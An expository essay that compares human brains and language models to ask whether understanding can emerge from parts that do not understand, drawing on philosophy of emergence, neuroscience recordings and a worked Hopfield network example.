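# Can understanding emerge from complex systems? Brains and language models compared

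## Understanding, emergence and how a language model works

A property is emergent when a whole has it, none of its parts has it alone, and it depends on how the parts are organised. Human understanding looks like an example, since people use their brains to understand sentences, yet no single neuron understands anything. Some conclude that understanding emerges from complex systems in general, and that a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might understand even though none of its components does. Others answer that such a model only multiplies matrices, or only predicts the next word. The usual reply is that these descriptions don't settle the question, or that the same reasoning would rule out understanding in brains too.

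Specialists have disagreed for years about whether language models can understand language. In *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) report a 2022 survey of researchers in natural-language processing. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49% disagreed. Models have improved enormously since then, but the question is still ambiguous. Two people can accept every fact about a system and still answer differently because they mean different things by "understand".

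### Three senses of "understanding"

Philosophers who write about understanding tend to start with how facts connect. You can know that it is raining by looking out of the window while knowing almost nothing else about rain, but understanding is less isolated. The epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021), takes it to mean grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information.

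The word "grasping" is important here, and Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, gives an example of what it adds. The gauges in his 1991 Volkswagen go dead, and a mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. He now has excellent reason to accept that the switch caused the failure, but no idea how it could. Accepting more such statements on the mechanic's word need not help. On an account Grimm takes from the philosopher James Woodward, he lacks the ability to answer "what if things had been different?" questions, which here means saying which changes would bring the gauges back and which would do nothing. Grimm has some sympathy for the reply that he does understand a little, since he can at least tell that the gauges would have worked with a good switch. In that case, his understanding and the mechanic's differ in degree.

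Alison Hills calls the same sort of ability "cognitive control". Someone who has it can manipulate a relationship in thought and draw inferences from it, rather than only repeat that the relationship holds. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen before. Kareem Khalifa objects that these abilities are "especially unspecial", because ordinary scientific testing of explanations already involves them. That dispute is about how understanding differs from knowledge, and both sides accept that understanding involves abilities.

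Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. LOOK-UP would therefore count as understanding more if understanding were the same as the test score. But for a time missing from the table, say 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives about 31 metres and LOOK-UP gives no answer. EQUATION also contains the general relationship between distance and time, while the table holds only instances of it. We can therefore look for a grasp of connections both in how a machine handles new cases and in its internal workings. A high score on familiar questions is weak evidence about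 either.

Understanding can also mean that a system's states are about something in the world. Chen and colleagues discuss an image classifier that sorts certain pictures into "class 949". On one view, 949 stands for strawberries because of the system's history. The training pictures showed strawberries, and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. In the same way, "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because a chain of speakers leads back to him. Some philosophers argue that language models inherit such chains from the people who wrote their training text. Critics require more, such as perception and movement, or an intention to communicate. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the critics' case with the word "tickle", which a language model can use correctly without ever having felt a tickle.

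The tickle example combines two complaints, that the word has no connection to tickles and that nothing is felt. The second concerns a third sense of understanding, conscious comprehension. Linda Zagzebski has argued that nobody can understand something without being aware of understanding it. Grimm objects with the case of a refrigerator that has stopped working. You find it unplugged and feel sure that you understand why it stopped, but in fact there was a short circuit, and somebody pulled the plug afterwards for fear of fire. The feeling of understanding is therefore not enough, but it doesn't follow that understanding is possible without any experience, and philosophers still disagree about that. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone who knows the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth may still gain something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. They also raise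 the possibility that experience is only a route to understanding. Perhaps one has to feel love to form an adequate internal model of it, but the understanding consists in having the model.

### Weak and strong emergence

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) use fluids to explain coarse-graining, which means replacing many low-level variables with a few higher-level ones that still predict what the system does. Following a glass of water molecule by molecule would require a position and a momentum for each of roughly 10²⁵ molecules. Engineers instead use a few bulk quantities, such as pressure, which no single molecule has, and equations that link them. A good coarse-graining makes the lower-level detail unnecessary, so once you know the pressure and the flow, the position of one molecule adds nothing to the forecast. The paper connects this with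 the physicist Philip Anderson's maxim "more is different", which means that large collections of parts call for new variables and new rules, even though every part still obeys the old ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Emergent Properties* describes emergence as a combination of dependence and autonomy. A tornado depends on the air and dust in it but not on any particular speck, and a meteorologist can understand tornadoes without knowing particle physics. Autonomy has to mean more than having properties that the parts lack, though. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, points out that filing cabinets and decks of cards have many such properties. If that were all emergence meant, it would be everywhere and not very interesting.

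Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, proposes a stricter test. Take a system and the rule that carries its parts from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from that rule and the external conditions, such as the starting arrangement, but only by simulation, that is, by working through the steps. His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment ago. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. That is the entire rule. Some patterns are easy to see through, like the "glider", five cells that shift one square diagonally every four steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws out debris and gliders in all directions, and nobody has found a way to tell from the rule whether it will grow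 forever except to let it run. (It settles down after 1,103 steps.)

Bedau insists that the need to simulate has nothing to do with human limitations. An ideal calculator would simulate much faster than we do, but she would still have to simulate. Chalmers defines weak emergence more loosely: the higher-level facts are unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level. Whether something is weakly emergent then depends partly on the observer's expectations. In both versions, the higher-level facts follow from the lower-level ones without any new law of nature, but the two versions classify some cases differently. The pressure of a gas at rest probably fails Bedau's test, since physicists can calculate it by averaging.

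Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not work out what seeing red is like, and that a world physically identical to ours but without any experience seems logically coherent. If he is right, there must be further basic laws that connect physical states with conscious ones.

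Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and useless to science. But he is criticizing Timothy O'Connor's version, in which the whole acts on its parts with a causal power that does not come from them. Chalmers's claim about consciousness does not require such a power, and he says he does not know whether emergent causation exists at all, so the charge of magic only partly applies to him. A better objection to his argument is to reject its premises about the scientist and the duplicate world, as many physicalists do.

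So "understanding emerges" may be true in one sense and false in another. If understanding is a graded ability to grasp connections and use them in new cases, weak emergence is enough, for a brain or a machine. If it means conscious comprehension, and Chalmers is right about consciousness, then no one could deduce that a system understands from a complete account of its parts alone. Whether a system's states are about the world is a separate question. If a state's meaning depends on its history, the organisation of the parts does not fully determine that meaning, because two systems with identical parts in an identical arrangement could differ in what their states are about.

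### Why "it emerges" is not yet an explanation

Calling a property emergent states a relation between two levels without giving the mechanism that connects them. "Pressure emerges from molecules" becomes informative once we add that molecules strike the wall of the pipe and push on it, and that the pressure is their combined push per unit of area. Krakauer and colleagues ask anyone who claims emergence in a system that learns or evolves, such as a brain or a language model, to describe both the large-scale property and the local mechanism that produces it. They require this because the parts of a fluid are nearly identical and follow simple rules, whereas experience or training adjusts the parts of a learning system one by one, and much of the resulting order comes from the environment. In a flock of birds, the known local mechanism is that each bird keeps its distance, matches its neighbours'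 direction and stays close to the group, and the large-scale property is that the flock as a whole steers around obstacles.

Bedau's definition shows how little the bare word delivers. The only known way to find out what a language model will write in answer to a new question is to run it, so its answers look like good candidates for weak emergence. But the same goes for a network of the same size with random numbers in it, which would produce gibberish. (Machine-learning researchers also speak of "emergent abilities" when a skill turns up unexpectedly in larger models, which is a separate use of the word.)

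### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) illustrates how it works with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy". A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At first, the vector for "it" contains no information about the student or the class.

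The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention mixes into every token's vector some information from other tokens, in proportions that the model computes from the text at hand. This is how the vector for "it" can come to carry something of "class" rather than "student". Each layer also contains many units, or artificial neurons, which add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function to the sum. After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one:

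P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get a high value. To write a whole paragraph, the program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the paragraph ends.

Developers set the weights by training the model rather than by hand. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous collection of text and code, often trillions of words, and at each point compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual penalty, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. An optimisation algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. Because the loss measures only how well the model predicts, not how the weights produce those predictions, the training task alone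 is not enough to determine what mechanism the finished network contains.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but is not very useful in conversation. Developers therefore train it further, first on example prompts with good responses and then on human rankings of its answers, so that it tends to be helpful, honest and harmless. The finished chatbot still produces one token at a time, but developers have adjusted its weights for purposes other than matching existing text.

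### Low-level descriptions and proving too much

"It multiplies matrices" and "it predicts the next token" are low-level descriptions of a language model. Such descriptions cover only a system's smallest operations or its training task. "Ions crossing membranes" is a low-level description of the brain. These descriptions are accurate but incomplete. "Molecules bumping into each other" accurately describes the water in a pipe, but nobody could tell from that phrase whether the water flows smoothly or churns.

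People often draw a conclusion about the whole from such a description. We can test their reasoning by asking whether it proves too much, that is, whether it would also establish something we know or firmly believe to be false. For example, the same reasoning would establish that water cannot have a pressure, because no molecule has one. A gauge on the pipe shows that this is false, even if no one can say where the reasoning went wrong. It is therefore unreliable to infer that a whole lacks a property because none of its parts has it, including when the parts are the units of a language model and the property is understanding.

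That removes one argument against understanding in machines without giving an argument for it. A sceptic can also repair the argument by naming a relevant difference, such as that people have bodies and deal with the things their words stand for. Enthusiasts can also prove too much if they argue that being a complex system of simple parts is enough for understanding, since that would mean a thunderstorm understands something.

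## The human brain: a whole that understands, made of parts that do not

A sceptic can accept that water has a pressure although no molecule does, and still doubt that understanding works the same way. A whole can have some properties only if its parts have them. For example, a wall contains no iron if its bricks and mortar contain none. If understanding were like that, a machine whose parts understand nothing would understand nothing either. The human brain is the standard counterexample because it understands although its parts do not.

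### The argument from parts

1. No neuron understands English.
2. Some people understand English, and they can do so only because their neurons work together.
3. So a whole can understand although none of its parts does.
4. So the fact that no unit in a language model understands anything does not show that the model understands nothing.

The philosophers Churchland and Churchland (1990) wrote in *Could a Machine Think?* that "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does". They were answering John Searle, who had imagined a gymnasium full of people passing signals to each other like the cells of a neural network. None of them understands Chinese, and Searle thought the network as a whole wouldn't either. The Churchlands replied that the individual people's lack of understanding is irrelevant, since individual neurons don't understand language either.

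The fallacy of composition is concluding that a whole has or lacks a property merely because each of its parts does. One counterexample, such as the brain, is enough to refute the rule that a system doesn't understand if none of its parts do. But it doesn't show that every system made of such parts understands, and a thunderstorm, for example, does not.

Churchland and Churchland calculated that a fair copy of a brain, with one person for each neuron and a child running messages for each connection, would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. If such a crowd reproduced all the pathways of a human brain and received the right inputs, they would assume by default that it thinks. They added that there is no guarantee, because the theory of the brain behind the copy might be wrong. Even this tentative assumption applies only to a connection-by-connection copy of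 a brain, and a language model isn't such a copy.

The argument from parts can only show that a particular model understands if we add the premise that the model has the organisation on which understanding depends. Timothy O'Connor, a philosopher who works on emergence, described the general requirement to Jonathan Moens in *From Birds To Brains* (2024) as "the right kind of organization". A thunderstorm, for example, presumably has the wrong kind. People who offer the brain as proof that complex systems can understand tend to omit this premise, although it is the only part of the argument specifically about language models.

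Nobody knows exactly which features of the brain are necessary for understanding. Churchland and Churchland argue that an artificial mind would not need all of the brain's features, just as a flying machine doesn't need to lay eggs. They cite electronic circuits that Carver Mead modelled on a cat's retina and a barn owl's cochlea. The circuits contain no neurochemicals, yet their output closely resembles that of the real organs. This is some evidence that the early stages of seeing and hearing don't require neurochemicals. It is weaker evidence about understanding, and the Churchlands themselves say that the artificial retina doesn't see anything, because it has no brain to send its output to.

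### Do brains understand, or do people?

It is hard to dispute that understanding depends on neurons. A stroke in the left temporal lobe can leave someone able to hear speech but not to understand it. In *How do neurons know?*, Churchland (2004) goes further and ties what she knows to the specific way her neurons are connected. Saying that her brain knows it is more controversial.

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006) that brains don't know or understand anything, and that only people and other animals do. They call attributing to a part something that only makes sense when said of the whole the "mereological fallacy", after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes. For example, an aeroplane flies but its engines don't, even though flying is an entirely mechanical process.

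Bennett and Hacker argue that knowledge consists of abilities, which animals show in what they do. When a small girl sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it, her behaviour entitles us to say she thinks the cat is there. Her prefrontal cortex can't go and look for the cat, or look puzzled if the cat isn't there. Bennett and Hacker agree that she could do none of this without the right neural structures, but they deny that those structures have the abilities they make possible.

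If Bennett and Hacker are right, the Churchlands' sentence is wrong as it stands, but the argument from parts needs only a small change, from the brain to the person. A person who understands English is made of cells that don't. Their view even provides a more striking example of a whole with a property its parts lack, because they count the brain among the parts that don't understand.

If what understands is a human being who looks, points and answers questions, then a neural network on its own corresponds to the brain, not to the person. The better candidate for understanding would be a whole system that acts, such as a chatbot in conversation or a program that controls a robot.

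Bennett and Hacker reject that candidate too, but for a different reason. A computer is a whole, so saying that it calculates doesn't confuse part and whole, but they think it is false. They compare the computer to a slide rule, which produces the results of calculations without anyone or anything calculating. To calculate in the literal sense, they argue, one must grasp concepts and follow rules that one knows. The comparison is weaker now, because language models can often explain their answers, find mistakes in somebody else's and adapt a method to an unfamiliar problem, none of which a slide rule can do. Since Bennett and Hacker judge knowledge by what it enables an animal to do, they can't treat these abilities as irrelevant. They could still object that producing text is too small a part of how a living human being behaves, but that objection would be about what the model does and wouldn't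 depend on its individual units' lack of understanding.

Others doubt that ascribing knowledge to brains is a fallacy. *The Nonsense View*, a book chapter on the dispute, argues that the criticism fails by its own standards and that neuroscientists who are aware of it don't endorse it. Their view matters because the criticism is about the proper use of words. If neuroscientists, who are competent speakers, still say that brain regions "remember" after hearing the objection, that is at least some evidence that the word has acquired a second use. Bennett and Hacker concede that people could adopt a second use of "conscious" for brains, but see nothing to recommend it.

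### Simpler and simpler subsystems

In *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007), Daniel Dennett defended applying psychological language to parts of the brain as a useful extension of its ordinary meaning. He agreed that no part of a brain has beliefs in the full sense. But a young child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor before she knows much about what doctors are, and he suggested that a region of the brain might similarly have a sort of belief that a nearby door is open.

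The suggestion is part of a strategy for explaining minds. Theories of the mind risk relying on a homunculus, a little man in the head who reads the incoming signals and understands them. Such a theory explains nothing, since we would then have to explain how the little man understands. Dennett avoids this problem by crediting the brain with simpler and simpler psychological abilities. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) contrasts his approach with Bennett and Hacker's position. Imagine that one subsystem picks out words from a stream of sound and another keeps track of who did what to whom. Each does much less than the person does. The word-finder in turn consists of simpler subsystems, one of which may detect only a rise in pitch. At the bottom are cells that fire when they receive enough input, and we can explain their firing without a homunculus.

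Bennett and Hacker think Dennett's strategy of saying that parts of the brain "sort of" remember or believe is hopeless. If the hippocampus only "sort of remembers", they say, then the explanation only sort of makes sense, and they ask whether a sort of belief gives a piece of brain a reason to act or only a sort of reason. They are right that the phrase explains nothing by itself, but Dennett's strategy doesn't need it. A researcher could propose that certain cells keep firing for a few seconds after a word ends, and that listeners lose track of the sentence when this firing stops. That claim can be tested whether or not anyone calls the firing memory. A more serious problem is that the strategy is still mostly a plan, because nobody has yet explained how people understand even one ordinary sentence all the way down to the level of cells.

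On Dennett's view, understanding does not suddenly switch on at any level, so the first step of the argument from parts, "no neuron understands English", is true in the way that "no single brick is a house" is true. Sceptics therefore cannot use it against machines. His view does suggest, though, that there may be no sharp answer about whether intermediate systems understand.

The best-known illustration of a mind made of mindless parts is *Ant Fugue*, a fictional dialogue in Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. An anteater has long conversations with Aunt Hillary, an ant colony. He draws trails in moist ground with a stick, the ants follow them, and after a while a new trail forms, which he reads as her answer. Achilles, another character, concludes that some of the ants must be very clever. The anteater replies that they are "as dumb as can be", and the Tortoise compares them to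 the cells of a brain. The anteater also eats ants, and insists that this is good for the colony, as a haircut is good for Achilles.

Achilles is making the mistake that the argument from parts is meant to prevent. He looks for the conversationalist among the ants because he can't find her anywhere else. The dialogue then describes levels in between, where ants form teams and teams form larger teams, somewhat like Dennett's strategy. The evidence that simple parts can produce conversation comes from people rather than from this dialogue, because real ant colonies don't converse and Hofstadter invented one that does.

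### If understanding is strongly emergent

The kind of emergence involved also affects how far the human case supports the machine case. If understanding is weakly emergent, it follows from what the neurons do and how they interact, so any other system with the relevant interactions will understand too, whatever its parts are made of. We may not know which interactions are relevant, but research on brains and machines could identify them.

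Suppose understanding requires consciousness, and Chalmers is right that consciousness is strongly emergent. Then the facts about a brain's cells don't settle whether its owner has experiences. Each of us knows directly only that our own brain comes with experience, and we generalise to other people because they are so much like us. To generalise to machines, we would need to know what Chalmers's additional laws apply to. If they apply to a pattern of interactions, as O'Connor's remark about organisation suggests, a machine with the right pattern would be conscious, but if they apply only to living tissue, even a perfect simulation of a brain would not be.

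If understanding is strongly emergent, the sceptic's inference still fails, because the parts lack strongly emergent properties just as they lack weakly emergent ones. But the analogy with the brain would then be a weaker reason to think that a machine understands, because two systems could match in every respect we know how to compare and still differ in whether they understand.

### What single neurons reveal about meaning

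Researchers can rarely record from single cells in a living human brain. They depend on patients who already need electrodes implanted there for medical reasons, such as finding where epileptic seizures start.

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from electrodes in such patients' medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Some cells responded to one particular person in very different pictures. One fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Researchers now call these "concept cells". Puffay, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information in the human hippocampus*, mention a later example, cells that encode Luke Skywalker regardless of which sense the information comes through.

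A cell that responds to Halle Berry has no information about her except what reaches it from other cells, and all it can do is fire more or less. Its response therefore doesn't show that it understands who she is, and doesn't contradict the first step of the argument from parts. Experimenters test a small sample of cells with perhaps a hundred pictures. If only one neuron in the brain responded to Berry, they would almost certainly have missed it, so very likely many cells do, and each of them probably also responds to things that the experimenters didn't show. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes concept cells as building blocks for memories of past experiences, and contrasts them with the more distributed representations that support general knowledge in the cortex.

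Research on artificial networks gives another reason for caution. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay and her team found units in a network trained on images that fired only when certain objects were present. When they traced the flow of information, they found that these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things, as The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* reports. Concept cells may well be more useful than these units, but their selectivity alone doesn't show that.

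Recognising a famous face also falls far short of understanding speech. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 people, who were awake during surgery to implant a brain stimulator. Each participant heard about 130 sentences on average. The team had sorted the words into nine groups, such as foods, animals and actions, according to how similarly English texts use them. Forty-eight of the neurons fired differently for words from particular groups, and most of these did so for only one group.

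The researchers then trained a program to guess a word's group from the firing of these 48 cells. On words that were not in its training data, it was right 36% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Most of its guesses were wrong, but it had data from only 48 of the brain's roughly 86 billion nerve cells.

Several controls help to separate meaning from sound. "Sun" and "son" sound the same, while "son" and "dad" sound different but both belong to the family group. On average, the neurons' responses differed more within pairs like "sun" and "son" than within pairs like "son" and "dad". Some participants also heard the same words in scrambled order, as in "to pirate with in bike took is one". Jamali and colleagues measured selectivity on a scale from 0, for a cell that responds alike to all groups, to 1, for a cell that responds to only one. In nine cells tested both ways, average selectivity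 fell from 0.34 in sentences to 0.19 in scrambled lists, so the cells were sensitive to how a sentence used a word. The program's guesses were most accurate for words that were easy to predict from the preceding ones (26% right, against 10% for the least predictable words). This fits the idea that the neurons track the sentence, but part of the signal may also reflect what listeners expected rather than what they heard.

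Concept cells seem to behave differently. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025) reports that cells in the medial temporal lobe respond much the same way in any context. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found that separate populations of neurons there work together to support memories of an item in its context. These results may be compatible with the prefrontal ones, because the regions are different and so is the meaning of "context". The words around "rose" determine whether it is a flower or a verb, but Halle Berry is the same person wherever one sees her.

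Newer recordings from the hippocampus also suggest that groups of cells represent meaning together. In October 2026 Vladimir Gubailovsky, writing in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, described a *Nature Neuroscience* study of ten epilepsy patients who listened to recorded stories. The activity of their hippocampal neurons reflected the meanings of words even after the researchers had accounted for sound and grammar. No single cell stood for a word; each word produced a complex response across the whole group. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* reports a separate study of bilingual people, in which hippocampal neurons organised meaning in a way that was not specific to either language.

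Patterns of activity across groups of cells help explain how a brain can distinguish so many meanings when each cell distinguishes so little. Ten cells that can each only fire or stay silent have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, and real neurons can also vary how fast they fire. If a cell fires more for food words than for others, its activity isn't enough to identify the word somebody has just heard, but it narrows the options, and other cells narrow them further.

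### From word meanings to understanding

When a program can work out a word's category from neural activity, the activity contains information that an experimenter can use, but the rest of the brain may not use it. Bennett and Hacker similarly point out that we can read a tree's age from the rings in its trunk, though nobody has written it there in code. Unlike tree rings, neurons send signals to other neurons, so the information could have an effect. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the person then understands something different. The studies of word meaning described here recorded activity without changing it.

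Understanding a sentence also takes more than knowing what its words mean. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a listener has to keep track of who did the biting. Jamali and colleagues say that how the brain combines words into the meanings of phrases and sentences remains an open question, but there are some leads. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues recorded from individual cells while people read, and found that a pronoun such as "she" reactivates the representation of the person it refers to. Because "she" could refer to almost any woman, the response must depend on what the person has already read. Mass General Research Institute's *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech* describes recordings from 579 neurons in people who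 were constructing sentences. Some neurons tracked parts of speech, and others tracked how words group into phrases.

None of this settles whether understanding requires consciousness, but a study at Baylor makes the question more pressing. Researchers played speech to patients under general anaesthesia, and neurons in the hippocampus still carried information about its meaning and grammar. Technology Networks' *Unconscious brains can still process language* notes that the findings cover one type of anaesthesia and one region of the brain. If the findings hold up, neural patterns that reflect the meanings of words can occur without consciousness, so finding such patterns is not enough to show conscious comprehension. Someone who counts any processing of meaning as understanding could say the patients understood a little. Most people would probably say the patients didn't understand, since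 they couldn't have answered a question about what they heard.

Jamali and colleagues also checked their participants this way before surgery. They read each person sentences such as "Eva placed a secret message in a bottle", asked what was in the bottle, and excluded anyone who couldn't answer all the questions.

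## Neurons and network units compared

A neuron is much more complicated than a unit in a language model, and brains also learn and use energy differently from language models. The argument from parts is based on treating units as counterparts of neurons, so these differences matter if understanding depends on something that neurons do and units don't.

### The unit and its origin

A unit takes in several numbers and puts out one:

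y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant called the bias, and f is a simple function. A common choice of f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. Inputs of 1 and 0.5 give 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the output is 1. Inputs of 0 and 1 give −1.5, so the output is 0.

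The unit began as a simplified neuron. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, assumed that a neuron either fires or doesn't. It fires when enough of its excitatory inputs are active at about the same time, but a single active inhibitory input blocks it completely. There were no adjustable weights. If a neuron has two excitatory inputs and needs both, it computes "and", and if it needs only one, it computes "or". (The number it needs works like a negative bias.)

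McCulloch and Pitts used such neurons to model an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin only briefly feels hot. Their network produces the illusion entirely through its wiring, which makes the neuron for heat fire if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier.

McCulloch and Pitts knew that real nervous systems learn. In their mathematics, they could replace a network that learns with a fictitious one whose connections never change, but they added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". The same caution applies to comparisons between brains and language models, because two systems can give the same outputs and work quite differently inside.

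### A memory that belongs to no single unit

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether useful abilities could arise from many simple neurons interacting, as magnetism arises from many atoms. His network is a memory that retrieves a whole item from part of it. For example, an ideal memory of this kind could find the reference to a physics paper from "& Wannier, (1941)", or even from the misspelt "Vannier, (1941)".

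Four units are enough to show how a Hopfield network works. Each has the value +1 or −1, as in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025). (Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0.) To store the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1), we set the weight between any two units to the product of their values in the pattern. The weight between units 1 and 3 is +1 because their values are the same, and the weight between units 1 and 2 is −1 because their values are opposite. No unit connects to itself.

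The network now starts from a damaged copy, (+1, +1, +1, −1), in which unit 2 is wrong. Each unit multiplies the values of the other three by the weights and adds the results. It then takes the value +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

| Unit | Value at the start | Sum of weighted inputs | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 + 1 + 1 = +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | −1 |
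| 3 | +1 | +1 − 1 + 1 = +1 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 | −1 |

Only unit 2 flips, which restores the pattern. The units update one at a time in random order, but here the order makes no difference. After the flip, the four sums are +3, −3, +3 and −3, so every unit keeps its value.

No unit contains the pattern. The three weights leading into unit 2 record only which of the other units it should match. If we store a second pattern, we add its products to the existing weights, so each weight then depends on both patterns.

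Hopfield also defined a quantity for the whole network, which he called E and which physicists call its energy:

E = −(sum over all pairs of units of wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

In this example, a pair contributes −1 if its values fit its weight and +1 if they don't. At the start, the three pairs that include unit 2 don't fit and the other three do, so E = 0. After the flip, all six fit, so E = −6.

The energy can never rise. When a unit's value changes by Δx, the energy changes by −Δx times the unit's summed input, which for unit 2 is −(−2)(−3) = −6. A unit only ever flips towards the sign of its input, so the change is always negative. There are only sixteen possible states, so the energy can't keep falling and the network must settle. (This proof requires the weight from unit 1 to unit 2 to equal the weight from 2 to 1, and likewise for every other pair.)

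Energy is therefore a coarse-grained variable, one number in place of four. It is enough to predict that the network will come to rest in a state where no single flip can lower the energy, but not which state, because the mirror image (−1, +1, −1, +1) also has an energy of −6. To predict the final state, Yampolskaya and Mehta use the overlap m, the average of each unit's current value times its stored value. It is 0.5 at the start and 1 at the end, and in this small network E = 2 − 8m². If the overlap is 0.5, the network always ends in the stored pattern, whichever unit was wrong. If it is 0, two units are wrong, and the result depends on which unit updates first.

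Krakauer and colleagues list this kind of memory among their examples of emergence. The local mechanism is a set of units with thresholds, and the large-scale property is a memory that corrects errors. But the four-unit network probably fails Bedau's stricter test, because we can prove which state it will end in without simulating it.

Larger networks don't always settle into a stored pattern. Hopfield stored five random patterns in a network of 30 units. When he started it with at most five values different from one of the patterns, it reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time. When he started it from random states, about 10% of trials ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. The network could store roughly 0.15 patterns per unit before errors became severe. When Hopfield made every connection run in only one direction, errors became more common but the memory still worked.

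He also overloaded a network of 100 units with 500 patterns. None of the patterns was stable, but at first the units changed faster when the starting pattern was unfamiliar. An observer could therefore usually tell familiar patterns from new ones by the overall rate of change.

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) shows that the update rule in a newer version of Hopfield's memory, whose units can take any value, is the same as the attention operation in a language model. The vector being updated corresponds to the damaged pattern, and the vectors it draws on correspond to the stored patterns. The match holds for a special case of the newer networks, and *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) uses the more general case to design a new kind of attention.

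The four-unit network has an ability that none of its units has, a known mechanism, and a higher-level description that predicts what it will do. Nobody says it understands anything. It can't explain or infer, and (+1, −1, +1, −1) isn't about anything unless somebody gives it a meaning. So understanding emerges in a language model only if the abilities that emerge are the ones that understanding consists of.

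### How many units is a neuron worth?

A neuron in the cortex receives thousands of inputs along branching fibres called dendrites. If it only added them up, one unit could imitate it fairly well. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, found that a network with a single hidden unit was enough to imitate a very simple textbook model of a neuron. Imitating a detailed computer simulation of a large cell from a rat's cortex took a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, where a channel is roughly one unit applied at successive moments. Given one moment when the simulated cell fired and one when it didn't, this network gave the higher score to the moment when it fired about 99% of the time.

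*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the published version of the study, gives a range of five to eight layers. Much of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, molecules in the dendrites whose response to one input depends on activity at neighbouring inputs. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the brain research centre where they work, puts the equivalent of one cortical neuron at about 600 to 900 artificial units.

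Later work casts doubt on the seven-layer figure. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that the original network did nearly as well with four layers. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) imitated the same simulated cell equally well with about 8,000 adjustable numbers, while the earlier network needed around 10 million. Their model has internal memories that fade over time, as the voltage and chemical concentrations in a real cell do. The figure of seven layers therefore partly reflects how poorly the earlier type of network suited the task.

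The number also depends on what the model is meant to predict. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 study that modelled a neuron as a two-layer network. That line of work predicted average firing rates, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues aimed to predict the timing of each spike to the millisecond.

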